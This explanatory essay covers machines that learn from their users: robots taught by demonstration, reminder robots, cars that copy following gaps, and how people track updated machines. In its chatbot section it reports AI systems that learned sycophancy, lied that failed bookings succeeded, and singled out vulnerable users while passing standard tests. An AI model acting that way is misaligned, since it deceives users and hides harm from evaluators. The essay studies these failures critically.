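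The formula can also give a perfect score of 0 when the robot misses part of a lesson, which can be dangerous. If the carer means to teach the robot to bring a tablet and to wait until the woman has eaten, but the robot learns only to bring the tablet, everything it learned was intended, so *S* = 1 − 1/1 = 0. Richter and colleagues give 0.5 for a similar case in their own examples. Dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended would give that score, and is the better choice for a robot that handles medicines.

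Even a corrected score would be hard to use in a home. The researchers could check exactly what the robot had learned because they wrote the puzzle's list of concepts themselves, but nobody has such a list for a household task like carrying tea.

### How poor teaching becomes dangerous

A good demonstration goes smoothly, so it doesn't show the robot what to do when something goes wrong, such as when a cup starts to slip. This is a particular problem for robots that choose each small movement by imitating what the teacher did in a similar situation. One mistake puts such a robot in a situation the teacher never showed it, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long could produce four times as many.

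A dynamic movement primitive is less prone to this because its spring keeps pulling the gripper towards the goal. But the spring will also pull an empty gripper there after the cup has fallen.

The teacher can add some of the missing examples by letting the robot try the task and correcting its mistakes. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* describes a method in which the teacher grasps the arm when it strays or stalls and moves it to where it should be, and the robot then carries on. This is sensible, but the daughter would have to practise with spills, preferably of cold water, to teach the robot about them.

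Exceptions are harder to teach, because a demonstration shows a robot what to do but not when to refrain. For example, a daughter may show a robot how to bring her mother a tablet at eight o'clock, but not think to show it a morning when her mother has already taken one from the packet.

A robot could ask about exceptions, but only if its designers have thought of the right questions. The virtual robot in *Train your robot in AR* asked yes-or-no questions about which foods an appliance could heat. One participant agreed that a microwave could heat an egg, and explained afterwards that they wouldn't recommend it but were "only asked if it could be used". Eggs can explode in a microwave, so the robot learned something hazardous from a true answer.

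Success can mislead the teacher too. The daughter will probably test the tea delivery once or twice, with the kitchen as it was that afternoon, and stop when it works. The scores for moved objects suggest that she would learn little from this about how the robot will perform the following week, when things may have moved. A robot that can't find the cup and brings no tea is often safer than one that gets the movement almost right, which could leave a full cup half over the edge of the table, within reach of someone with poor eyesight.

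### Can feedback make novices good enough?

Robot designers can reply, with good reason, that these are early results and that better feedback will turn novices into adequate teachers. In the experiment by Moorman and colleagues, combined feedback nearly tripled the overall score, people who received live warnings kept their advantage when the warnings stopped, and practice helped even without feedback. The headset also lets a teacher check for a bad path before the real arm moves. Many household jobs don't require perfect teaching, since a fork on the wrong side of a plate harms nobody and the family can try again.

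A robot that handles hot drinks or medicines needs to be much more reliable. Even with both kinds of feedback, the arm missed about a third of the checkpoints on tasks its teachers had known about, and more than half after the objects had moved. Participants with less experience of robots also tended to use the headset less. This link was weak, but it suggests that the people who most need the headset's help may be the least likely to get it. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could use the headset to spot a movement that would hurt someone.

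Feedback therefore helps novices teach better, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes their teaching safe. Until there is, a robot's maker shouldn't treat a successful lesson as proof that the robot can do a hazardous job, and will need to check the taught skill or limit what the robot can do.

A study at Georgia Tech should give a better idea of how well carers can teach a robot. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit people who look after older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, none with a background in robotics or computer science. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a realistic house on campus, with automated feedback but no live advice from a robotics expert. One group will make three visits, the first for training with videos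 of an expert, and the other will make only the last two. On the last visit, everyone will invent and teach their own tasks.

As of August 2026, this study had a design but no results. The researchers plan to compare how much of each task the robot completes, how well people predict this, and how people rate the system's usability, their workload and their trust in the system. They haven't listed a measure of safety.

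## What goes wrong when a machine learns from its user's habits and reactions?

The daughter knows she is teaching the robot when she guides its arm, but a machine can also learn from actions that nobody means as lessons. For example, the woman waves a reminder away, the carer switches the robot off to mop the floor, and a driver in a hurry follows too closely. A machine that treats these actions as evidence of what people want will often be right, but it can also learn something that nobody asked for and that hurts its user.

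### How a machine infers what someone wants

Researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a formula that gives each possible behaviour of the robot a score. The robot has to estimate this function from what the person does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many ways of doing this share one assumption, which is that people choose among options and tend to pick the one that leads to higher-scoring robot behaviour:

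P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

Here *c* is what the person did, *r* is the reward function, and ψ(*c*) is the robot behaviour that *c* stands for. The sum covers every option *c*′ the person had. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option, and when β is zero, she picks at random. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward functions would make her choice likely.

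For example, suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the woman wants her medicine reminders or that she doesn't. A reminder scores 1 if she wants them and −1 if she doesn't, and silence scores 0 either way. The robot starts out 90% sure that she wants them, and β is 1. She then dismisses three reminders in a row. Each dismissal is about 2.7 times as likely if she doesn't want reminders, so the probability that she wants them falls from 90% to 31%. If the designers had set β to 2, it would fall to about 2%.

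The calculation is correct, but she may have dismissed reminders because she was on the phone, had already taken the tablet, or disliked the robot's voice. The robot had only two possible explanations, so it counted every dismissal as evidence against reminders. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, adaptation may do more harm than good, and the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

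Other signals can mislead a robot too.

| Signal | What the machine infers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | The behaviour was better or worse than she expected | She judges only what she notices, and harm may come weeks later |
| A correction, such as pushing the arm aside | A path close to the corrected one is better | She corrects what bothers her, which may not be what endangers her |
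| An override or the off switch | Standing still was better than carrying on | She may have wanted quiet, or space to mop |
| Habits and the state of the home | People act, and arrange their homes, as they prefer | A habit may come from haste, pain or luck |

### A following distance that suits the driver

Suppose a car has learned from its driver to keep a time gap of 0.8 seconds, which is 24 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car ahead then brakes hard. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, they need the same distance to stop, so the gap shrinks only by the distance the following car covers before its brakes come on. This distance is its speed multiplied by the reaction time.

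| Who brakes | Reaction time | Gap needed | Result with a 24 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 0.5 s | 15 m | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| The driver, taking over | 1.0 s | 30 m | 6 m too short, so the cars collide |

If both cars brake at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the driver hits the car ahead while going about 29 km/h faster than it.

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear car avoids a collision as long as the time gap between them is longer than the reaction time of whoever brakes it, regardless of speed. A gap of 0.8 seconds gives the machine enough time to react but not the driver, so the learned preference for that gap is safe only while the machine does the braking. Driver assistance can't guarantee this, because the driver is supposed to step in when the system fails.

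It is also optimistic to assume that both cars brake equally hard. If the car ahead slows at 8 m/s² and the following car manages only 7, perhaps because its tyres are worn, the machine needs a gap of about 23 metres and has one metre left. If the following car manages only 6 m/s², the machine needs almost 34 metres and crashes as well.

A driver's accident record isn't enough to tell whether her following distance is safe. She may have kept a gap of 0.8 seconds for twenty years without an accident because the car ahead rarely brakes hard enough to cause one. She may also have been watching the brake lights several cars ahead, with her foot ready to brake. A car that learns from her driving measures her gap but not her attention, so it can copy the gap after she has stopped paying attention.

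Jeon and colleagues point out that adapting to users takes control away from designers. They think this may be desirable for home robots but not for safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars, where designers might have to constrain the adaptation in advance. That division is too simple, because a home robot that handles medicines is also safety-critical.

### Reminders that annoy

The medicine robot could also learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earns approval. Suppose the woman snaps at seven reminders out of ten and thanks the robot for the other three. If a complaint counts as −1 and thanks as +1, reminding her scores −0.4 on average and silence scores 0, so the robot learns to stop reminding her. The score doesn't include missed tablets. They may cause a fall or a hospital stay weeks later, but nobody tells the robot about the connection. Once it stops reminding her, it also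 gets no more reactions to reminders, so it can't learn whether she would now welcome one.

Preventing the robot from unlearning the reminders is the obvious remedy, but it can reduce the robot's social credibility. Menon and Holthaus define this in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* (2019) as how well a robot obeys the social norms of the place where it works. A robot loses credibility by, for example, interrupting people at bad moments. Earlier research they cite found that reminders irritated people when they came too often, at inopportune times or in a "mechanical" voice.

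Social credibility matters for safety because assistive robots mostly prompt people to act instead of acting for them. A warning that the oven is on helps only if the user turns the oven off. If the robot's credibility falls below what Menon and Holthaus call the disengagement threshold, the user may ignore the robot or switch it off, and so miss the important warnings along with the trivial ones. Menon and Holthaus mention drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would help.

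Their paper argues a position without testing it, but Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian later ran a small experiment, described in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* They asked 30 people to solve sudoku puzzles in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. A robot interrupted them four times to report hazards: an oven left on, kitchen power sockets left on (twice) and another robot overheating. With half of the participants, the robot kept a comfortable distance, faced them and said "Excuse me?" With the others, it passed too close, interrupted from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" The hazard warnings had the same wording for both groups.

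Menon's appendix to *Considering human/machine interactions* reports that 71% of people with the polite robot responded when it mentioned the sockets for the second time, compared with 31% of those with the rude one. For the oven, the figures were 79% and 50%. These percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 people, not the two groups of 15 that the researchers describe. Holthaus and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, and they varied the robot's manners, not how often it gave reminders. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that people ignore an unpleasant robot, and doesn't show whether a robot that adapts its reminders would do better.

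Menon recommends that a robot with little credibility left should drop, delay or soften alerts that aren't safety-critical, such as offers of food or drink. This is sensible, but someone has to decide in advance which alerts are critical. If the robot decides from the user's reactions, it may treat a medicine reminder as no more important than an offer of food.

A better design would let the robot learn when and how to remind her, but not whether to. *Adaptive Cognitive Orthotics* (Rudary, Singh and Pollack, 2004) combined reinforcement learning with reasoning about fixed time constraints in a reminder system for people with impaired memory. In simulation, the system personalised itself to a user and adapted to both short-term and long-term changes. A robot built this way could learn that the woman likes her reminder after the radio news, while keeping it within the period her doctor allows.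 The researchers tested only a simulated user, so the results don't show whether a real person would be less annoyed by the reminders.

### Chatbots that learned to please

Chatbot developers have already trained systems on the approval of ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

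The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI's automated tests and A/B tests had generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Tests that measure approval are bad at detecting sycophancy because sycophancy increases approval.

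OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case.

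The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

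The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Safeguards helped only partly. In the therapy setting, mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. They had chosen settings where they expected trouble and had no real users, so their results show that these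 failures can happen but don't show how often they would.

A later experiment at Meta did use real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained the chatbot with this prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

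| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The prediction model sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues used the safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

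### How much of this applies to robots

These are all chatbots, so the evidence doesn't transfer directly to a machine that carries tea. But a robot that learns from approval has the same incentive, and will come to favour whatever earns approval. Its user can only judge what she sees. The woman can't see whether the robot really checked her tablets, just as the simulated customers couldn't see that the booking had failed. A robot that uses a language model to talk to people could also have exactly the same problem as a chatbot.

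The more elaborate behaviour is less likely to transfer. A car that tunes a single number can't flatter or lie to its driver, although it can still settle on a dangerous value. One household also supplies very little data. Han and colleagues trained their prediction model on a million examples, whereas the woman may react to her robot a few dozen times a day. Her robot is therefore less likely to learn a complicated trick, but a few unusual reactions could change its behaviour more. Williams and colleagues expect that giving each user a separate model would worsen the effects they found, but they didn't test this.

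Faults may also be harder to notice in a home. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could see within days that something was wrong. If a woman's robot stops reminding her to take her tablets, she may be the only person who could notice, and she may be glad not to be reminded.

### Several people, one robot

The robot also has to deal with three people who disagree. Suppose it moves the cup's position halfway towards each correction. The woman wants the cup 5 cm from the table edge and her daughter wants it 25 cm away. If they take turns correcting the robot, the cup ends up about 12 cm from the edge after the mother's corrections and 18 cm after the daughter's. Neither gets what she wants, and the position depends on who corrected the robot last.

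In practice, the person who is there most often will have the most influence. This is probably fair for the cup, since it's the woman's table, but it could be dangerous for the tablet she has to take after food. The carer knows this rule but visits only occasionally, while the woman may ask for the tablet before breakfast every morning. If the robot just counts requests, the carer will have the least influence despite knowing the most about the medicine.

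Better statistics won't settle whose preferences the robot should follow. Jeon and colleagues show how to combine many signals by multiplying their probabilities, but their formula assumes that all the signals reflect a single reward function. They describe how to combine different people's preferences ethically as an open problem. A robot could keep a separate profile for each person, but it would still have to either give the woman her tablet before breakfast or not. Someone would have to decide who has authority over what, for example by giving the carer control over medicine timing and the woman control over her cup.

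People also often share the work of reminding. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) discusses earlier work by Rehm and Krummheuer, who designed a reminder robot for a woman with a brain injury and the staff who cared for her. They argued that designers should treat reminding as "socially distributed". In the example, the daughter might phone at eight to ask about the tablet. A robot that does not account for her call would record its own reminder as unwanted, when the user had only heard the same thing twice.

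Some of the people affected cannot influence the machine. The driver ahead of the hypothetical car never agreed to a gap of 0.8 seconds, but would be hit if it proved too short. At home, a robot can infer preferences from how people have left things, such as shoes lined up at the entrance, an example from Jeon and colleagues. But the robot may not know who put them there. If a guest leaves a walking stick across the hallway, the robot could learn to leave it where the woman might trip over it.

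### When the user's memory declines

Inference from behaviour depends on β, which measures how reliably a person's choices reflect what she wants. The designers may have set β for someone whose choices are consistent. If the woman develops dementia, she may refuse a tablet because she doesn't recognise it or thinks she has already taken it. A robot that still uses the old β would treat her refusals as a firm preference and learn to stop offering the tablet, even though she now depends on it more.

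How a robot learns to respond to a user's refusal depends on what its designers reward. If they reward approval, it learns to prompt her less, but if they reward completing the task, it may learn to prompt her more and could end up nagging someone who has a good reason to refuse. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a medication robot for dementia care that adapts its help, and argues that this help should range from general reminders to detailed guidance on each step. It reports results from healthy adults and people with a stake in dementia care, which can't establish that such a robot keeps patients safe as their dementia worsens over months.

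Rewarding a machine for keeping its user in a good mood is reasonable for some tasks. *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy* (2021) describes a robot that learns how to talk with people with dementia about their memories. The robot is rewarded for encouraging them to talk and keeping them in a generally positive mood, which are the aims of the therapy. The same reward would be dangerous in a robot that hands out medicines, because letting a patient skip a tablet may be the quickest way to cheer them up.

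The finding about the 2% of vulnerable users is also worrying here. The simulated users whom the chatbot learned to exploit were gullible or too dependent on it, and people with dementia can be both. A maker that looks only at its customers' average satisfaction could easily miss harm to those with dementia.

### When user and machine adapt to each other

So far, only illness has changed the user's preferences while the machine learned them, but the machine's own behaviour also changes what people are used to. Suppose the driver gets used to whatever gap the car keeps, and then follows 0.1 seconds closer than that when she drives manually. If the car moves a tenth of the way towards her gap after each trip, its gap shrinks by 0.01 seconds each time. A gap of 1.8 seconds becomes 0.8 seconds after 100 trips, or ten weeks of commuting. The gap keeps shrinking after that, because the driver has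 no fixed preference for the car to learn.

Approval shifts in the same way. Jeon and colleagues cite studies showing that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A user who has come to expect little may thank a robot for mediocre work, and the robot will learn that such work is good enough.

Williams and colleagues simulated a chatbot that changed what its users did and then learned from the result. It advised users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit that the setup was unrealistic, so it's better evidence that this feedback loop is possible than that it's common.

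At home, a person and a robot can each adapt sensibly to the other and still cause a missed dose. Suppose a woman starts taking her tablet when she hears her reminder robot coming down the hall, then waves the reminder away because she no longer needs it. The robot learns that she doesn't want reminders and stops coming. But she was relying on the sound of its approach, and she may have stopped using her pill organiser months ago, so she could forget the tablet.

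If the robot raises an alarm after months of silence, the woman may not believe it. Menon and Holthaus cite a study in which airline pilots tried to debug their automation when it behaved unexpectedly, and they suggest that untrained users might do the same with a robot. She could spend the first minutes of a kitchen fire trying to return the robot to normal.

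## Can people predict a machine that keeps changing?

People often don't notice when a robot's behavior has changed. The robot looks the same after an update or a month of learning, and most of what its user knows about it is still true, so she may not find out what has changed until she relies on the old behavior.

### Predictable to whom?

Whether a machine is predictable depends on who has to predict it. Engineers need to know what it can do in every situation it might meet. If a car's software can't choose a following gap shorter than 1.5 seconds, they can check the stopping distances for every gap a driver could teach it, without knowing which gap a particular car will keep on a given day.

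The user has to know what the machine will do next, early enough to respond. Bystanders have to guess from what they can observe. The driver behind the car and a guest in the woman's hallway haven't read any release notes and may never have seen the machine before.

A machine can be predictable to one of these people but not to another. The hypothetical car learns its gap by a rule that is simple arithmetic to an engineer, but the driver never sees that rule. The woman may know exactly where her robot will put the cup, but its maker has never seen her table and could not predict it.

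Even engineers can find a car already on the market hard to predict. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* reports that performance in tests varied from car to car and from one run to the next in the same car. The cars did worst on seemingly simple tasks such as detecting a lane departure. The report also warns that over-the-air updates may introduce hidden safety problems.

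Engineers can measure how much a machine surprises bystanders. Information theory defines the surprise of an event as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave it. If a driver thinks there is an even chance that the car ahead will brake at an amber light, the surprise when it brakes is 1 bit. If the road ahead is clear, she might put the chance at one in a thousand, and the surprise is about 10 bits. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) argues that automated cars should avoid surprising other road users, and that engineers could use models of surprise to evaluate a car during development and as part of its driving system.

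### How a mental model goes out of date

Users build a mental model mostly from experience. If the robot has stopped for the woman's walking frame 20 times out of 20, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 14% of the time. After 300 successes in a row, that limit falls to about 1%, and the woman could reasonably stop watching the robot.

Both figures apply only if the robot stays the same. If an update changes how it detects obstacles, the 300 successes are weak evidence about the new version, and the count should restart from zero. But she has no reason to think anything has changed, so she stays as confident as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people who see an AI system do well may carry their higher expectations into later tasks, even quite different ones.

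Some users' mental models are wrong even before the system changes. *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Mental Models of Autopilot?* reports that most new users understood what Tesla's system could do, but some misunderstood where they couldn't use it, particularly in cities, or didn't realise that they had to supervise it.

### A better machine and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that making a machine more accurate does not always make it safer when a person has learned which of its answers to check.

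Researchers hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also do the work themselves, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

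Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new version made mistakes only where the old one had, such as on small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it also failed on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than people normally did with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its faults again. Their scores settled after a while.

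Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, *C*:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose an old version is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to catch the errors in the other 20. The new version is right in 90 cases, but 8 of its 10 errors are in cases the old version got right. It is still right in 72 of those 80 cases, so its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. If the user keeps checking only the original 20 cases, she can catch the 2 errors there but will miss the 8 new ones.

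| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Final result | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 0 | 100 right | $3.20 |
| New version, old habits | 2 | 8 | 92 right | $1.60 |
| New version, after relearning | 10 | 0 | 100 right | $3.60 |

The update halves the machine's errors, but it also halves the earnings of the user who had learned how the machine behaved. A careless user who accepted every answer would instead go from earning nothing to earning $2.00.

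Ordinary retraining can produce compatibility scores much lower than 0.9. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. One model that predicted deaths in hospital became more accurate overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. They proposed adding a penalty during training for errors in cases the old version got right. This made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy at first, though high compatibility led to a greater loss.

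Players in this game could relearn quickly because they immediately lost 16 cents when they trusted a wrong answer, but a household may not find out for weeks that its robot now confuses two similar packets of tablets.

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) later tested whether people notice a change at all. In the experiment, 252 people used face-recognition software to help them identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, the software randomly used either an old or a new model, and participants had to say whether the model had changed since the previous trial. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there had been one and in about 62% of cases where there hadn't.

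The models were clearly different, with the old one returning 378 possible matches on average and the new one only 20. The new model was also much better at finding correct matches, but the people using it improved only a little. They found 63% of the available matches instead of 56%, and were no better at avoiding false ones. Each trial used a different photograph, which made a change in the model harder to spot than it would be in a robot that does the same job every morning. But a home also varies from day to day, so a user could easily attribute a change in the robot to the light or a moved chair.

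### What drivers have experienced

Tesla drivers have lived with changing software for more than a decade. In 2015, a wireless update let suitably equipped cars steer themselves and change lanes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015), some owners immediately tested the system's limits with their hands off the wheel. One ignored warnings until the car swerved across the centre line towards oncoming traffic.

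Mica Endsley, an expert on how people keep track of what automated systems are doing, kept a diary of her six months driving a Tesla Model S. Her 2017 study, *Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes problems with forming a mental model, confusion over which mode the car was in and unexpected interactions between modes. One driver's diary can't show how common these problems were, but most owners know far less about automation than she did.

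Some updates have been faulty. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a test version of Full Self-Driving soon after releasing it because it caused false collision warnings and could make cars brake unexpectedly. The company then recalled more than 11,000 vehicles. After an over-the-air update in October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler hybrids lost power while people were driving them. The Jeep update did not involve learning, but it affected drivers just as suddenly.

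To cope with updates, some of the 103 Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) tried each new release on the same stretches of road. If it did badly, they stopped using it until the next one. This is sensible, but it amounts to unpaid testing on public roads, and a familiar route won't reveal faults that appear only elsewhere. An airline would retrain its pilots after a comparable change, but a driver in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described having to rebuild trust after each update by relearning what the system could and couldn't do.

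A Hyundai recall in May 2026 shows why drivers' expectations matter. According to TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026), the collision-avoidance software could brake suddenly and earlier than drivers would expect. People in the cars behind couldn't have known about the fault. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of cars hit from behind, with four injuries.

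The problem was in the original software, and the remedy is an update that changes when the car brakes. Hyundai says it has "tuned" the new software to match drivers' expectations more closely. Some owners will have had about two years to get used to the old timing, so they will have to adjust even to this improvement.

### Announcements and previews

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine has changed, which is necessary but doesn't achieve much by itself. Mohanty and colleagues also spent two weeks following ten experienced users of a photo-identification website who could switch between models labelled "old" and "new". Seven preferred the new one, but the users developed conflicting theories about how the two differed. One guessed that the new model also read words written on the photographs.

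An announcement is useful if the user can work out from it what to do differently. The woman can act on "the robot may no longer stop for objects lower than your knee", but not on "improved navigation". The announcement also has to reach her. If the daughter set up the account, the message will probably go to the daughter's phone, and the carer may never hear about it.

A machine can also show its user the old and new behaviour side by side and let her choose. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this online with 280 people. Participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls and try to avoid lava on a grid, and they corrected its moves. The software then picked an updated version that better matched their corrections. In a group that received updates automatically, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent's performance across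 different boards.

Some participants saw both versions on the board where they had given their corrections, and others saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of judgements in the most-different group were correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group. The same-board group therefore did worse than if they had guessed at random, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm.

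Even so, the same-board group felt they could see better how their feedback changed the agent. A robot that only repeated the tea delivery the daughter had just taught it might therefore please her without helping her spot a harmful change.

The method is harder to use in a home. The researchers' software could find the most revealing board because it had a formula for scoring the agent's performance. If a robot's maker had an equally good formula for scoring how the robot carries tea, the maker could reject most harmful updates without asking the user. A more realistic version of the method would look for situations where the robot's movements differ most, but many of those differences wouldn't matter.

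*Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) argues that people are unlikely to spend enough time studying such examples outside normal use, and proposes previews during ordinary driving instead. The person keeps control while a stand-in for the new autopilot announces what it would do. Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues built a prototype in a driving simulator for *AutoPreview* (2021). The approach lets a driver compare the new software with her own judgement on roads she knows, at little risk. But a week of commuting may not include an emergency stop, so she could approve the software without learning how it handles one.

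### Showing abilities and intentions

Displays can show users what a machine can do now, so they don't have to remember what it did before. *Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) describes an augmented-reality system that labels objects with the actions a robot can perform on them and explains what the robot can't do. Participants formed accurate mental models of the robot's limits. A display like this would be valuable after an update, provided that its information about those limits is correct. If the robot had wrongly learned that it can carry a full cup, the display would label the cup as safe to carry.

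Understanding a learning machine also doesn't guarantee better control over it. In *A Human-Centered Perspective on Interactive Robot Learning*, Beierling and Vollmer summarise a study in which 48 people either watched a robot learn minigolf or helped to teach it. Some also saw an augmented-reality display of the robot's hidden learning process. Teachers with the display gained the most understanding, but their robots made a median of 9 successful shots, compared with 13 for teachers without it. Beierling and Vollmer suggest that the display may draw attention away from the training.

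Cars can also display what they are about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested such interfaces in a driving simulator during silent failures, in which the automation stops working properly without warning. The results suggest that an interface can indirectly help drivers take over by improving their awareness of the situation. A simulator can't show whether drivers would still look at the display after a year without a failure.

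A robot can also show its intentions by the way it moves. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which an observer expects if she already knows the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets her work out the goal early. Suppose the tea and the tablets stand side by side. A straight reach is the most predictable movement towards the tea, but until the last moment it looks much like a reach for the tablets. If the arm swings a little wide on the tea's side, the woman can tell sooner that it is going for the tea.

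In a later experiment, Dragan and colleagues found that people worked more smoothly with a robot when its motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. Legible motion is particularly useful in a machine that changes, because the observer doesn't need to know how the machine behaved last month. It also helps guests and passers-by who haven't been told about a change. But it gives only a second or two of notice, and it can't show that the robot has learned not to do something, such as bring a tablet.

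### Slower changes and a way back

Engineers can limit how fast a machine changes, so that users have time to adjust. If the invented car could shorten its following gap by no more than 0.02 seconds a week, it would take more than seven months to go from 2 seconds to 1.35. But a driver may be less likely to notice a slow change than a sudden one, and the gap ends up just as short. The case for limiting the rate of change rests more on argument than on experiments, and it seems at least as important to limit the total change since the user last agreed to a change.

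Compatibility scores have the same weakness if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a maker releases ten updates, each with a score of 0.95. If the new errors are spread evenly and no later update repairs them, only about 60% of the cases that were safe at the start remain safe. The maker should also compare each new version with the one the user learned.

Letting users return to an old version gives them some protection when other measures fail. The website users in Mohanty and colleagues' diary study used this option, preferring the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Solomon and colleagues' participants could also reject updates, and those who had seen the greatest variety of cases ended up with better agents than people who received every update automatically.

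Undoing a change is easy when the machine has learned a single number, such as a time gap. Restoring an old software version is riskier, because it may contain a fault that the maker has since repaired. Going back also changes the machine's behaviour again, which may surprise anyone in the household who had got used to the new version. The user has to suspect the update before she can undo it. A maker could keep old preferences available while insisting on safety repairs, but it would have to design the software to separate the two and still decide which changes need approval before they reach anyone.

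### Can adaptation make a machine easier to predict?

Adaptation may also make a machine more predictable. A car that brakes when its driver would have braked doesn't surprise her, and a robot that puts the cup where its user always reaches for it is easier to live with than one that follows a factory rule. A fixed machine can violate its users' expectations every day. For example, the original software in the cars Hyundai recalled braked at moments that made no sense to drivers.

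Some evidence suggests that tailoring updates to individuals helps. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended Bansal and colleagues' training method so that updates preserved what mattered to each user. Choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 13% on average. In one test, the gains ranged from about 4% to about 60% across "users". These were categories of people in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so the result shows that the calculation can work but not that anyone found a machine easier to predict.

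The argument is strongest when one person has a stable expectation and the machine stops changing once it meets that expectation. It is weaker for the tea robot, because the woman, her daughter and the carer expect different things. It also doesn't cover bystanders. If the car learns to brake as late as its driver does, she will find it natural, but the driver behind her may not.

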